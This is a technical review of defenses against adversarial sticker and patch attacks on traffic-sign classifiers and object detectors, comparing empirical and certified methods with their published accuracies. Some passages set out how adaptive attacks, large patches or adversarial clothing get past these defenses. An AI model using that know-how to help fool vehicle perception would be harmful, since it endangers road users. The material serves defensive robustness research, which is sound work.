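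Shua and colleagues tested the new sign designs against two kinds of attack, with separate designs and classifiers for each. Against faint changes spread over the whole image, accuracy rose from 49.3% to 74.4%, which is their headline gain of 25 percentage points. The attack closer to adversarial patches used four square stickers that together covered about 5% of the image. It had full access to the classifier and searched for the most damaging position for each sticker. Accuracy under this attack rose from 67.5% to 83.9% with a ResNet-18 and from 45.3% to 69.9% with MobileNet, a smaller network. In both comparisons, the classifiers for the old signs and those for the new signs all had adversarial training, so the gain comes from the design.

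Clean accuracy also rose slightly. In an online study, participants who had first looked at a list of the signs and their meanings correctly identified 93% of the signs designed to resist stickers and 94% of the ordinary ones. The difference was not statistically significant.

Shua and colleagues say their approach is not ready for use on roads. The experiment covered seven types of sign, including road works, slippery road and no overtaking, but no speed limits. The images were synthetic, made by placing the symbols in 14 photographed scenes and varying the light, blur and noise, and the stickers were digital. The gains are also purely empirical. The researchers tried to prove robustness to the faint changes with a verification program, but it failed to verify a single image, and they attempted no such proof for stickers.

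Shua and colleagues did not combine the new designs with PatchCleanser, but there is reason to think the two would work well together. A color that fills the whole symbol stays visible unless a mask covers the entire symbol, so a red 3 and a blue 8 would differ even if only their edges showed. A colored band around the rim would stay partly visible under any two masks of the size used on GTSRB. The colors would need to be chosen carefully. In their tests, giving the seven symbols very different colors without further optimization helped less than changing the symbols alone. Drivers with color blindness would also need some other way to tell the signs apart.

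## Segment-and-Complete: finding and removing the patch

PatchCleanser doesn't locate the sticker, so it needs a classifier that still works when areas anywhere in the image are hidden. A defense that could find the sticker would have to hide only that area, and it could also protect the detector. The best-known defense of this kind is Segment-and-Complete, which Liu and colleagues presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2022.

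A network called the patch segmenter marks suspicious pixels, and shape completion extends the marks to full squares. The detector then receives the image with those squares painted black. The detector needs no retraining. Removing a patch can also help it detect objects far from the patch, because detectors use context from much of the image.

### Teaching a network to mark patches

The patch segmenter is a U-Net, a type of network that gives an output for every pixel. The segmenter estimates the probability that each pixel belongs to a patch and marks every pixel where that probability is above 0.5.

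Training has two stages. Liu and colleagues first attacked a Faster R-CNN detector to produce 55,000 images with patches of 100×100 pixels, and trained the segmenter on most of them to lower the loss

L = −Σ [M log p + (1 − M) log(1 − p)]

where M is 1 under the patch and 0 elsewhere, and the sum runs over all pixels. The loss is low if p is close to 1 on the patch and close to 0 everywhere else.

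This trains the segmenter to recognize such patches, but an attacker who knows about the segmenter can look for a patch that it misses. The second stage, self adversarial training, prepares the segmenter for such attacks. The training algorithm puts a patch at a random place in an image, adjusts the patch's pixels to maximize the segmenter's loss, and then trains the segmenter to mark that patch correctly. Unpatched images also count toward the loss, with a weight of 30%, so that the segmenter doesn't learn to mark everything.

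These images don't need human labeling because the patch's location is already known. This stage doesn't use the detector, so the same segmenter can protect different detectors. The second stage took about eight hours on ten graphics cards for COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. Adversarial training of the detector took 32 hours per pass through COCO.

### The completion rule and its proof

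The segmenter may still miss part of a patch, especially under attack. If the defender knows the patch is a square of s×s pixels, shape completion can fill in the rest.

Let M̂ be the set of marked pixels and Q any s×s square in the image. The distance d(M̂, Q) is the number of pixels on which the two disagree, which means unmarked pixels inside Q plus marked pixels outside it. (This is called the Hamming distance.) Shape completion covers all of Q if

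d(M̂, Q) ≤ γs²

and does the same for every other s×s square. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much disagreement it tolerates.

If the marks differ from the true patch in at most γs² pixels, the covered area is guaranteed to contain the whole patch. The true patch is an s×s square, so the algorithm tests it. By assumption it passes, so the algorithm covers all of it. No smaller area would give the same guarantee, because every covered pixel lies in a square that passed the test, and given only the marks, any such square could be the patch.

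With a 4×4 patch and γ = 0.25, the algorithm allows 0.25 × 16 = 4 wrong pixels. Suppose the segmenter misses the patch's left column and marks the other three columns, or 12 pixels. The true patch differs from the marks in four pixels, so it passes. The square one pixel to the right also passes, since it contains the same 12 marked pixels and four unmarked ones. The square one pixel above the true patch fails because it contains seven unmarked pixels and leaves out three marked ones, a distance of 10. The algorithm therefore covers a 5×4 area (width × height), which contains the whole patch and four harmless pixels.

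If the segmenter misses one more pixel, every square has a distance of at least five and the algorithm covers nothing. The patch also fails the test if the segmenter marks it perfectly but adds five stray pixels at the other end of the image.

Testing every square is fast. If T is the number of marked pixels in the whole image and N the number inside Q, then d = s² + T − 2N. A table of running totals gives N for any square from four entries, so computing time grows linearly with the number of pixels.

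### Unknown sizes and shapes

If the defender doesn't know the patch's size, the algorithm applies the rule to every size on a list and covers everything that passes. For COCO, the list was 25, 50, 75, 100 and 125 pixels.

The choice of γ is harder. If it is too low, a few errors by the segmenter are enough for nothing to be covered. If it is too high, the algorithm blacks out a large area around the patch. At γ = 1, every square would pass even with no marks at all, and the whole image would turn black. Liu and colleagues therefore start low and raise γ until some square passes:

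γₜ = 1 − 0.9 × 0.7^(t−1), for t = 1 to 15

The first values are 10%, 37% and 56%, and the last is 99.4%. If nothing passes at 99.4%, the algorithm treats the image as having no patch.

This search weakens the guarantee. Suppose the list contains the sizes 2 and 4, and the segmenter marks only a 2×2 corner of a 4×4 patch. The marks match a 2×2 square exactly, so the search stops at the 10% tolerance and leaves the other 12 pixels of the patch visible. The true patch differs from the marks in 75% of its pixels, so it would have passed only at the fifth tolerance, 78%, which the search never reaches. The guarantee holds only if the segmenter's error is within the tolerance at which the search stops.

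When patches may not be square, the system removes the raw marks as well as the completed squares. A perfectly marked circle differs from the square around it in 21% of the square's pixels, so the rule can cover the circle when it allows a 37% difference. The defense was trained only on square patches but remained effective in tests with circles, rectangles, diamonds, triangles and ellipses, though it sometimes removed more than the patch.

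Multiple patches are a bigger problem. Suppose an image has two equal patches far apart and the segmenter marks both perfectly. Any square that contains one patch has a distance of at least s² from the marks, because those on the other patch count as errors. No square passes when γ is below 1, so completion adds nothing and the defense depends on the segmenter's marks alone.

### Why the guarantee is not a certificate

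Unlike a certificate, shape completion's guarantee holds only for patches that the segmenter marks accurately enough. The segmenter is a neural network, and an attacker can choose the patch's pixels to mislead both it and the detector. The proof does not limit how many pixels the segmenter then gets wrong. Self adversarial training makes large errors less common on the patches that the training algorithm finds, but it gives no guarantee for other patches.

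PatchCleanser's theorem also depends on a premise, two-mask correctness, but researchers can check it completely on a clean image. To check Segment-and-Complete's premise, they would have to run the segmenter on every possible patch at every position, or prove a limit on its errors. Liu and colleagues do neither, and they don't claim the defense is certified.

Even a limit on the segmenter's errors wouldn't guarantee correct detection. After the system removes the patch, the detector has to find the right objects in an image with a black area in it, and the guarantee doesn't cover this step. In some of the failures Liu and colleagues show, the patch hid an object, and blacking out the patch doesn't bring the object back. In others, the detector took the black area itself for an object, since black blocks resemble some of COCO's categories, such as televisions, suitcases and, more seriously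 for a car, traffic lights. Liu and colleagues suggest training the detector on images with random black blocks to avoid this mistake.

A poster that covers a sign's whole face is the worst case, because removing it from the image also removes the sign, which is the goal of a hiding attack. But complete removal is the right outcome for a free-standing fake sign.

### The original results

Liu and colleagues tested the defense on 1,000 COCO images with one square patch at a random place in each. The ordinary attack, unlike the adaptive one, targets only the detector. These are the mAP scores for 100-pixel patches at the 0.5 threshold:

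| Defense | No patch | Ordinary attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Adversarial training of the detector | 40.2 | 18.6 | 18.6 |
| JPEG compression | 45.6 | 37.2 | 18.0 |
| Spatial smoothing | 46.0 | 38.1 | 17.5 |
| Local Gradient Smoothing | 42.7 | 35.2 | 15.9 |
| Segment-and-Complete | 49.0 | 45.0 | 44.0 |

The three methods that compress or smooth the image lost nearly all their benefit under adaptive attack, while Segment-and-Complete lost one point. It also did not reduce performance on images without a patch.

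In an ablation, the researchers added the parts of the defense one by one to measure what each contributed. On COCO, under adaptive attack, the segmenter reached only 18.7 after the first stage of training. Self adversarial training raised this to 40.5, and shape completion raised it to 44.0. On xView, a collection of overhead images, the three figures for 100-pixel patches were 11.1, 15.4 and 22.1, compared with 5.3 without a defense. Shape completion, the part with a guarantee, therefore contributed more than self adversarial training on xView but added little on COCO, where most of the protection came from the segmenter, which has no guarantee.

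The adaptive attack was a serious attempt, since Liu and colleagues tried three versions and reported the most damaging one. But the test conditions favored the defense in several ways. The main tests used only patch sizes that the algorithm tries. The patches were noisy patterns made with the same optimization method as the training patches. The defense also did well against two other attack methods, but these are closely related to that method. None of these patches had to work after being printed.

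### Photographs of printed patches

Liu and colleagues also tested the defense on APRICOT, a collection of 1,011 photographs of 60 printed patches. These are appearing attacks, designed to make a detector report an object that isn't there. APRICOT gives only a box around each patch, which is too coarse for training a segmenter, so Liu and colleagues drew exact outlines by hand and published them as APRICOT-Mask.

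The researchers trained a new segmenter on 873 APRICOT photographs, which show 54 patches, and tested it on the other 138, which show six. An attack counted as successful if the detector reported the attacker's chosen object with a confidence above 0.30 and at least a slight overlap with the patch. The defense lowered the success rate from 7.97% to 2.17%.

The attack succeeded in 11 of 138 photographs without the defense and in 3 with it, so the result rests on a difference of eight photographs of at most six designs. The attack was weak even without the defense, and it was not adaptive, because the patches are older than the defense.

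In *DisPatch*, Ma, Aldeen and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on the 873 photographs with three detectors. Targeted success fell from 8.2% to 3.0%, much as Liu and colleagues had found. But when they counted any false object at the patch as a success, the rate fell only from 42.4% to 41.1%. With one detector, SSD, it rose from 31.5% to 43.7%. This could be because the detectors mistook the black area for an object. Even these results may overstate how well the defense works, because Liu and colleagues had trained their APRICOT segmenter on most of these photographs.

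Whether this matters for a car depends on the false object. A defense helps if it turns a phantom stop sign into a phantom suitcase, but it may not help if the result is a phantom traffic light.

### How it ranks now

Later tests of Segment-and-Complete mostly use hiding attacks on pictures of people with patches on their bodies. Zheng and colleagues ran the largest comparison, with 11 detectors and 13 attacks. The table shows the average precision for detecting people, the lowest result, and the computing time per image for some of the defenses. The attacks had full access to the detector but did not target the defense.

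| Defense | Mean | Lowest | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | not reported | none |
| Segment-and-Complete | 60.9 | 20.6 | 44 ms |
| Local Gradient Smoothing | 71.6 | 29.6 | 832 ms |
| NAPGuard | 75.9 | 46.9 | 459 ms |
| PAD | 76.1 | 41.0 | 32,100 ms |
| NutNet | 76.5 | 55.8 | 71 ms |

Segment-and-Complete doubles the undefended score and is the fastest of the nine empirical defenses, but ranks only sixth in accuracy. The three most accurate defenses look for patches in different ways. NAPGuard is a detector trained to draw boxes around patches. PAD looks for areas that don't fit their surroundings and outlines them with a large general-purpose segmentation model. NutNet divides the image into blocks and removes those that a network trained on clean images can't reproduce well. A car at 50 km/h travels about one meter while NutNet processes an image and about 450 meters while PAD does,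 so PAD is too slow for driving.

Adaptive attacks had broken Local Gradient Smoothing years earlier, yet it also ranks above Segment-and-Complete here, so this ranking is a poor guide to how the defenses would do under adaptive attack.

The number of patches explains little of the gap. On YOLOv3, one of the detectors, Segment-and-Complete scored 61.9 with one patch per image and 57.3 with three, while NutNet and NAPGuard scored about 87 with one. The kind of patch seems to matter more. Patches meant for printing are usually smoother than the noise that Liu and colleagues used in training.

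On two attacks that used natural-looking patches made with image generators, Segment-and-Complete changed average precision by −0.01 and +0.19 points, which means that it found almost none of the patches. But these attacks were much weaker than a common noisy patch. They left the average precision of undefended detectors at 71 to 73, while the noisy patch lowered it to 34 without the defense and 52 with it. A person wearing a natural-looking patch that the defense missed was therefore easier to detect than one wearing a noisy patch that it partly removed.

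Better training data helps the segmenter considerably. Zheng and colleagues retrained it on their own collection of 94 types of patches. Its score against one of the natural-looking attacks rose from 68.5 to 76.5. Against two attacks that were not in the collection, it rose from 4.2 to 71.3 and from 34.3 to 64.5. Much of the defense's weakness therefore comes from the published segmenter's training, not from the idea of finding and removing patches. But NAPGuard also improved with the new data and still scored higher on all seven attacks.

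### Stronger attacks

Liu and colleagues reported a loss of a single point in the original Segment-and-Complete paper, but Zheng and colleagues found that adaptive attacks bypass the defense easily. Both results can be correct, because the original tests covered one family of attacks and Zheng and colleagues used a different search to find patches that the defense doesn't resist. Such weaknesses are to be expected when a defense's guarantee depends on an unproven premise.

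*Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) confirms the weakness on a detector that already had adversarial training. Average precision under attack was 55.46 both with and without Segment-and-Complete, which suggests that the segmenter marked almost nothing. The paper's own method, which blurs areas with unusually strong contrast at several scales, raised the score to 88.00 under the most damaging of three attacks designed against it. NAPGuard reached 82.13. Segment-and-Complete did much better in a test with older videos of people in patterned clothes, which nobody had designed to get past the defense, and raised the score from 0.23 to 60.80 in one case.

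Larger patterns defeat most defenses. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, printed a pattern on a shirt and trousers and filmed two people wearing them. The detector missed the wearer in 96.09% of frames without a defense, and neither Segment-and-Complete nor NAPGuard changed that rate. The best of the nine defenses still failed in 64.84% of frames. The researchers had computed the pattern against other defenses, not Segment-and-Complete.

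The same study found that Segment-and-Complete can hurt detection even when there is no attack, which may matter more on an ordinary road. In simulated images of people in clothes with a random, harmless pattern, it cut the detector's average precision from 88.52 to 48.46, presumably because the segmenter took the clothes for a patch and removed them. The original paper found no loss of performance on clean images, but those images were not full of bold patterns, as a street with graffiti, posters and shop windows might be.

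The defense can also fail against barely visible patches. Liu and colleagues found that it became less effective as they tightened the limit on how much each pixel could change. In *IAP*, Dutta and Zhang (2025) chose the patch's position and colors so that people would hardly notice it. Their attack fooled image classifiers protected by Segment-and-Complete every time, while other patch attacks succeeded at most 11.6% of the time. These tests used digital images, and a printer and camera could easily lose such faint changes, so the attack is less of a threat to road signs than its success rate suggests.

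### Replacing the patch instead of blacking it out

DisPatch, by Ma, Aldeen and colleagues, avoids black areas. An image generator redraws the picture in two passes, each time filling in half the squares of a checkerboard from the other half. The system then compares the new picture with the original and replaces the areas that changed most. A patch should change a lot, because the generator has learned from clean images and is unlikely to reproduce it. If the system replaces a harmless area by mistake, the new content is still plausible.

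Across three hiding attacks on pictures of people, the average mAP was 68.6 without a defense, 70.1 with Segment-and-Complete, 87.2 with PAD and 89.3 with DisPatch. DisPatch takes 0.32 seconds per image on a data-center graphics card, and its designers recommend it for recorded video, not for driving.

They also report that it withstands adaptive attacks, but the evidence is weak. They designed the attack to find a patch that both fools the detector and survives the redrawing, and the two goals conflicted. The resulting patches were so ineffective that even the undefended detector kept an mAP of 76 to 86, so a better attack might still succeed. PAD's good results under adaptive attack are open to the same doubt. Zheng and colleagues attribute them to a complex model that makes the attacker's calculations difficult, and a better attack might overcome that difficulty.

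The newer methods may also lose their lead on more detailed images. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), a study of attacks on autonomous driving, reports that PAD and NAPGuard work well on the pictures of people common in this research. On high-resolution datasets, PAD often missed the patch or found only a small part of it, and sometimes removed buildings instead, while NAPGuard's accuracy in locating patches fell by half.

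### What is missing for traffic signs

None of these tests is specific to traffic signs. COCO's categories include stop signs, but Liu and colleagues report only the average over all categories. *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (2025) comes closest to a road test of Segment-and-Complete, using vehicles with patches in the CARLA driving simulator. A retrained segmenter removed noisy patches perfectly but missed a camouflage-like mosaic, and shape completion hid so much of the scene that detection became harder.

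The stickers in the best-known attacks on signs are a poor match for the patches these segmenters are trained to find. Eykholt and colleagues fooled their classifiers with plain black and white rectangles, and McAfee's technicians used a strip of black tape. Neither has a noisy pattern, and both look much like the ordinary tape, dirt and graffiti that a defense should leave alone. A segmenter trained on photographs of such stickers might find them, but it would probably also black out parts of many harmless signs. A useful test would report both the share of attacks the defense stops and the share of ordinary damaged signs it causes the detector to miss.

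## Certified alarms, and certificates for whole road scenes

Certified detection is easier to achieve than PatchCleanser's certified recovery, because the system may raise an alarm instead of returning the correct label.

### Raising an alarm when masked predictions disagree

*Minority Reports Defense* (McCoyd, Park and colleagues, 2020) slides a gray square across the image one pixel at a time and classifies the image at every position. Against 5×5-pixel patches, it uses a 7×7 square, which gives a 22×22 grid of 484 predictions for a 28×28 image. The square is two pixels wider and taller than the patch, so nine neighboring positions hide the patch completely, and their predictions form a 3×3 block in the grid.

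Every 3×3 block votes for a label if its nine predictions agree, and abstains otherwise. The system returns the label if all the votes match, and raises an alarm if they don't.

Suppose every block votes "stop" on a clean photograph of a stop sign. Wherever the attacker puts a patch, one block contains only predictions made with the patch hidden, so it still votes "stop". The attacker may control all the other blocks, but if any of them votes for another label, such as "45 mph", the alarm goes off because two labels have votes. Otherwise the system returns "stop". The photograph therefore has a certificate. If even one block abstained on the clean photograph, there would be no certificate, because the attacker might put the patch where that block is the one that hides it.

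The full version lets a block vote if its average confidence, excluding the lowest value, meets a threshold, so the block no longer has to be unanimous. A lower threshold lets more blocks vote, which produces more certificates but also more false alarms. On CIFAR-10, one setting had 92.4% clean accuracy and 43.8% certified accuracy, and another had 78.8% clean and 77.6% certified. These figures count an alarm on a clean image as an error.

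Moving the mask one pixel at a time is too slow for large images, so later defenses use a covering mask set like PatchCleanser's, often with 36 masks. They also use a simpler agreement rule, which raises an alarm if any masked prediction differs from the prediction for the whole image. A clean image has a certificate if every masked prediction is correct.

Every image that meets PatchCleanser's two-mask condition also meets this one. When Xiang and colleagues gave both defenses the same masks on ImageNet, Minority Reports certified up to 74.3% of the images, but at a lower clean accuracy than PatchCleanser, which certified about 60%. With its threshold set to match PatchCleanser's clean accuracy of about 84%, Minority Reports also certified about 60%. An alarm therefore loses much of its advantage if false alarms have to be rare.

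### What a car could do on an alarm

Xiang and colleagues point out that an attacker can force Minority Reports to abstain every time. The patch only has to change some of the masked predictions and leave others unchanged. A sticker meant to cause a misreading then works much like a hiding attack, except that the car gets a warning that something is wrong.

A driver could take over the decision, but a driverless car needs another fallback. It could keep the previous speed limit, but that is dangerous if the sign lowers the limit from 100 to 50. It could look up the limit on a map, but the map may not include temporary signs.

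When the masked predictions disagree about a speed limit, the car could also obey the lowest one. If the clean version of the image has a certificate under the agreement rule, the correct label is always among the predictions, because one mask hides the patch. A car that sees a mixture of 50 and 100 km/h and obeys the lower limit will therefore not exceed the true one. However, an attacker who knows this rule could design a sticker that produces a prediction of 5 km/h under a few masks, making the car brake hard on a highway. Using a map to set a minimum plausible limit would reduce this danger.

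Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2024) designed *CrossCert* to guarantee that, on some images, an attacker can't trigger the alarm. It runs PatchCleanser and a voting defense on the same image, returns PatchCleanser's label, and raises an alarm if the two labels differ. If both defenses have a certificate for the clean image and agree on its label, no patch can change either label, so the system returns the right label without an alarm. The paper calls this unwavering certification.

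If only one of the two defenses has a certificate, its label will still differ from any wrong label the other returns, so an attack may cause an alarm but not a silent error. CrossCert also certifies some images for which neither defense has a certificate alone. For each patch position, it determines which wrong labels each defense might return. If the two can never return the same wrong label for the same position, every successful attack sets off the alarm. To make this analysis possible, Zhou and colleagues change PatchCleanser slightly so that it tests every first-round mask, not just those whose labels differ from the majority, and raises an alarm whenever it falls back on the majority label.

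On ImageNet with 2% patches, CrossCert had 81.8% clean accuracy. It guaranteed detection for 63.2% of images and a correct label without an alarm for 39.5%. The latter guarantee matters more for a driverless car, because an attacker can't deprive the car of an answer on those images. The 39.5% is lower than PatchCleanser's 57.8% certified accuracy in the same experiment because CrossCert's guarantee also requires the voting defense to succeed.

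### More certificates, and more false alarms

The agreement rule gives no certificate if even one masked prediction is wrong. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a 50 km/h sign from GTSRB. The classifier identified the sign correctly without a mask, but predicted 100 km/h under some masks. A patch in an area hidden by one of those masks made it predict 100 km/h with every mask and with none. All the predictions agreed, so there was no alarm.

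Their defense, HiCert, also uses the classifier's confidence. It raises an alarm if any masked prediction differs from the prediction for the whole image or has a confidence below a threshold τ. HiCert certifies a clean image if every wrong masked prediction has a confidence below τ.

To see why this is enough, suppose a patch makes the classifier answer "100" for a 50 km/h sign. With the mask that hides the patch, the image is the same as it would be without the attack, so its prediction and confidence are too. If that prediction is "50", it disagrees with "100" and sets off the alarm. If it is wrong, its confidence is below τ, which also sets off the alarm.

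Zhou and colleagues tested HiCert on GTSRB with a 32×32-pixel patch on images enlarged to 224×224 pixels. The classifier, a transformer first trained to reconstruct images with large parts missing, identified 97.5% of clean signs correctly.

| Alarm rule | Certified accuracy | Correct label and no alarm on clean signs | False alarms on correctly read signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement only | 74.3% | 74.3% | 24% |
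| HiCert, τ = 0.5 | 80.7% | 69.0% | 29% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.8 | 91.7% | 54.1% | 45% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.9 | 96.6% | 39.9% | 59% |

The last two columns are calculated from other figures in the paper. HiCert raises no alarm on a correctly read sign when all the masked predictions are correct and confident, and PatchGuard++, an older defense, certifies a sign under the same condition. The same calculation for ImageNet reproduces the published false alarm rates, which rise from 16.0% with the agreement rule to 48.6% with HiCert at τ = 0.8.

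HiCert's 91.7% at τ = 0.8 includes clean signs that set off the alarm, which McCoyd and colleagues would count as errors. By their stricter measure, HiCert scores 54.1%, below the simpler rule's 74.3%. At τ = 1, HiCert would certify every image and raise an alarm on every image.

HiCert is still useful where an undetected error is far worse than a false alarm. On ImageNet, 97.5% of the clean images that raised no alarm at τ = 0.8 had the correct label, compared with 91.3% under the agreement rule. Zhou and colleagues suggest handling false alarms by taking several photographs in quick succession. A car's camera already does this, but averaging over frames would not help much if the same sign kept setting off the alarm.

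The choice of classifier also matters a lot. Against 16-pixel patches on GTSRB, the agreement rule certified 82.2% of the signs with the transformer above but only 42.8% with a ResNet-50. This fits Saxena and colleagues' finding that a sign classifier needs training on partly hidden images.

Zhou and colleagues also used digital patches to attack 500 images from each collection, in what they call "actual" attacks. These attacks targeted the classifier and ignored the alarm. On GTSRB, at least one harmful patch got past the agreement rule for 6.8% to 18.8% of the signs, depending on the patch size. HiCert missed harmful patches on fewer signs. An adaptive attack, which would also try to avoid triggering the alarm, might find more harmful patches that go undetected.

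### A certificate for the image in front of the car

With certified detection, the label on a particular camera image could be wrong even if there is no alarm, because the clean version of that image might not have a certificate. MRCert, the later defense that uses up to four masks, can certify the camera image itself. It is a recovery defense, so it aims for a correct label rather than an alarm.

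Zhou and colleagues assume that the camera image is either clean or contains one patch, at any position and no larger than an assumed size. If MRCert certifies the image, no further patch within that size can change the image's label. The clean image differs from the camera image by at most one such patch, so it would get the same label.

Even with this guarantee, the label may be wrong, as with voting, because MRCert might misclassify the clean sign too. The guarantee fails if there are two separate stickers, because replacing one patch no longer restores the clean image. Zhou and colleagues outline an extension to more patches, but it needs two masks per patch to check that every attacked version of an image will get a certificate.

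For 38.7% of ImageNet images, MRCert guarantees that every version with one 16-pixel patch gets both the correct label and a certificate. With 32-pixel patches, the share is 15.6%. This additional guarantee lowers ordinary certified accuracy for clean images, which is 39.5% against 32-pixel patches, compared with 53.4% for PatchCURE with the same network.

The results are much better when the classes are few and look very different. Zhou and colleagues attacked 500 images from the ten-class ImageNette collection with 32-pixel patches. Among the patched images that fooled the undefended classifier, MRCert returned the correct label with a certificate for 80.2%, compared with 24.8% on ImageNet. They did not test traffic signs, where many types differ only in a small symbol that four masks could easily hide. Certification is also slow, taking 34 hours on one graphics card for the 50,000 ImageNet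 test images, or about 2.4 seconds per image.

### Certifying that a detector finds the sign

All of these defenses assume the image contains one object and needs one label. A detector has to find an unknown number of objects, and a patch can affect only some of them. Certified detectors therefore certify each object separately, and certified recall is the share of labelled objects that are certified.

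*DetectorGuard* (2021) presents the first provable defense of detectors against hiding attacks. It runs an ordinary detector alongside a robust classifier that predicts whether each part of the image contains an object. The system raises an alarm if the classifier finds an object where the detector has drawn no box, and otherwise returns the detector's boxes.

An object has a certificate if the classifier is guaranteed to detect it under any allowed patch. An attacker can still make the detector miss the object, but the alarm then goes off because the object has no box. The alarm doesn't show whether the missed object is a stop sign or a parked car. The tests used PASCAL VOC and COCO, which contain everyday photographs, and KITTI, which contains driving scenes with labels for vehicles and people but not traffic signs.

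*ObjectSeeker* (2022) describes a way to recover the object instead. The method draws vertical and horizontal lines across the image. For each line, it masks one side and runs an ordinary detector on the other, then swaps the sides and repeats. Some of these masks remove the whole patch, and the detector can then find the object in what remains visible. Several masked images may contain the same object, so a second step removes duplicate boxes without losing the guarantee. The same masks can remove patches of many shapes and sizes, so the defender doesn't have to design them for a particular patch.

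How much of the object is left depends on where the patch is. Suppose a sign is 60 pixels wide and a patch is 20 pixels wide.

- **Far from the sign.** A line can pass between the patch and the sign, so one mask removes the patch and leaves the whole sign visible.
- **Near the sign.** This also works if one of the lines runs through the gap. Otherwise, the mask that removes the patch cuts off the edge of the sign as well.
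- **On the sign.** If the patch is in the middle, any vertical cut that removes it leaves at most 20 of the sign's 60 columns. The detector has to recognize the sign from a third of its width.

Certified recall should therefore be highest for patches far from the object and lowest for patches on it, where a sticker meant to hide a sign usually goes. Even if the detector finds the sign, it may draw its box around only the visible strip. A classifier that identifies the sign in a second step might then receive a crop without the digits.

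Both defenses' guarantees cover hiding attacks but not appearing attacks. ObjectSeeker's masks help it find additional objects, so they don't remove a false sign that the detector has already reported. Appearing attacks are probably the easier of the two on production cars that keep signs in memory.

### Several labels for one scene

Listing the kinds of object in a picture is a simpler task than drawing boxes around them. *PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) treats this task as a separate yes-or-no question for each class, such as "is there a stop sign?" It protects each answer with a certified defense for ordinary classifiers, here PatchCleanser with 36 masks. If the correct answer has a certificate, no patch can change it. Counting every answer without a certificate as an error gives lower bounds on precision and recall.

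This count is too pessimistic when there is only one patch. For example, a photograph might show a dog, a bicycle and some people, with no certificate for any of the three answers. But if the dog and the bicycle are vulnerable only to a patch in the lower left, and the people only to one near the top, a single patch cannot make all three answers wrong. Jacob and colleagues record the vulnerable positions for each class and look for the position where a patch would cause the most errors.

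The table shows average precision for a patch covering 2% of the image.

| Images | Clean, no defense | Clean, with defense | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (80 classes) | 91.1 | 85.3 | 44.9 |
| PASCAL VOC (20 classes) | 96.1 | 92.6 | 56.0 |

Taking the patch's position into account raised the certified figure for COCO from 41.8 to 44.9. The guaranteed precision was 56% at a certified recall of 50%, but only 26% at a certified recall of 75%. At the higher recall, nearly three in four of the objects the system listed could be wrong in the worst case.

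Unlike ObjectSeeker, PatchDEMUX also covers appearing attacks, because it can certify that a stop sign is absent. But its output is a list of labels without positions. If a frame shows a 100 km/h sign over the highway and a 50 km/h sign on the exit, a correct list contains both limits but doesn't indicate which one applies to the car.

### From a cropped sign to a full frame

The published figures allow only a rough comparison between cropped signs and whole scenes. On GTSRB crops, the certified accuracy of Saxena and colleagues' best system was 64% of its clean accuracy (60.0% compared with 93.7%). PatchDEMUX, which also uses PatchCleanser, kept 61% of its clean average precision on PASCAL VOC and 53% on COCO. The two systems were tested with different measures on different images, and PatchDEMUX's results are for listing mostly everyday objects. The loss is probably larger for signs in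 a full frame, because signs are small and a mask can easily hide small objects. Jacob and colleagues attribute part of the drop on COCO to this problem.

Size also limits what any defense can certify. Suppose two frames are identical except that one has a stop sign where the other has empty roadside. If the whole sign fits inside the allowed patch, an attacker can turn either frame into the other. A system with a certificate for "stop sign" on the first frame must therefore also report a stop sign on the second, where there is none, so at most one of the two frames can have a certificate for the correct answer.

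A patch covering 2% of the image is a small sticker on a cropped sign, but in a 1920×1080 frame it is a square about 204 pixels wide, larger than many signs. A useful guarantee for full frames has to assume a much smaller patch, such as one 20 pixels wide for a sign 60 pixels wide. To keep its masks to 40 pixels wide, so that they don't hide the whole sign, PatchCleanser would need 91 × 51 = 4,641 masks instead of 36, and more than 10 million pairs of masks. ObjectSeeker needs far fewer because each of its masks covers everything on one side of a line. With a line every 21 pixels in each direction, it would need 284 masks.

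Certifying the detector and the classifier separately does not certify the two together. Suppose, for illustration, that 70% of signs had a certificate for detection and 60% had one for classification. The share with both could be anywhere from 30% to 60%.

Even a sign with both certificates might not be safe. The classifier's certificate holds only if the crop stays the same outside the patch. But in a two-stage system, the crop comes from the detector's box, which a patch can shift or resize while the sign is still detected. Almost every pixel of the crop then changes, so the original certificate no longer applies. To certify the whole system, a defender would have to check every crop that an attacker could make the detector produce.

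## Which real stickers the guarantees cover

Almost all reported certified accuracies are for a single square patch, usually covering 1 to 3% of the image. A real attacker could use several patches or a larger one. In their 2023 survey, Xiang and colleagues identified only three defenses with useful certified accuracy against two patches, and only five against patches covering more than 10% of the image.

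### From percentages to inches

In the GTSRB test by Saxena and colleagues, the patch was 5 pixels wide in a 32-pixel image. If a 36-inch stop sign fills the image exactly, the patch corresponds to a sticker 5.6 inches (14 cm) square. GTSRB's crops include a border around the sign, so the equivalent sticker is between 6 and 7 inches wide. Without that border, the same certificate covers a 7.5-inch sticker on a 48-inch stop sign and a 3.75-inch sticker on a 24-inch one.

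Researchers mostly test attacks with larger stickers. In REAP, Hingun and colleagues used patches ranging from one 10-inch square to two 10×20-inch rectangles, about the size used in some earlier physical tests. D'Urso and colleagues tested three patch sizes with a small research car. At the closest distance, the patches covered 6.3%, 10.7% and 14.2% of the camera image. They would cover at least as large a share of a crop around the sign.

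PatchCleanser's results on ImageNet give some idea of how larger stickers would affect certified accuracy. The sizes in inches in the table are for a 36-inch sign that fills the image.

| Patch width in a 224-pixel image | Share of image | Width on the sign | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 pixels | 1% | 3.6 inches | 66.4% |
| 32 pixels | 2% | 5.1 inches | 62.1% |
| 39 pixels | 3% | 6.2 inches | 59.0% |
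| 64 pixels | 8% | 10.3 inches | 46.1% |
| 112 pixels | 25% | 18 inches | 20.5% |

REAP's smallest sticker therefore corresponds roughly to the 64-pixel patch. The smallest square that can contain a single 10×20-inch sticker is 20 inches wide, which is larger than any patch in the table. When Xiang and colleagues set PatchCleanser up for patches 192 pixels wide, even its clean accuracy fell to 0.1%, because the masks covered almost the whole image.

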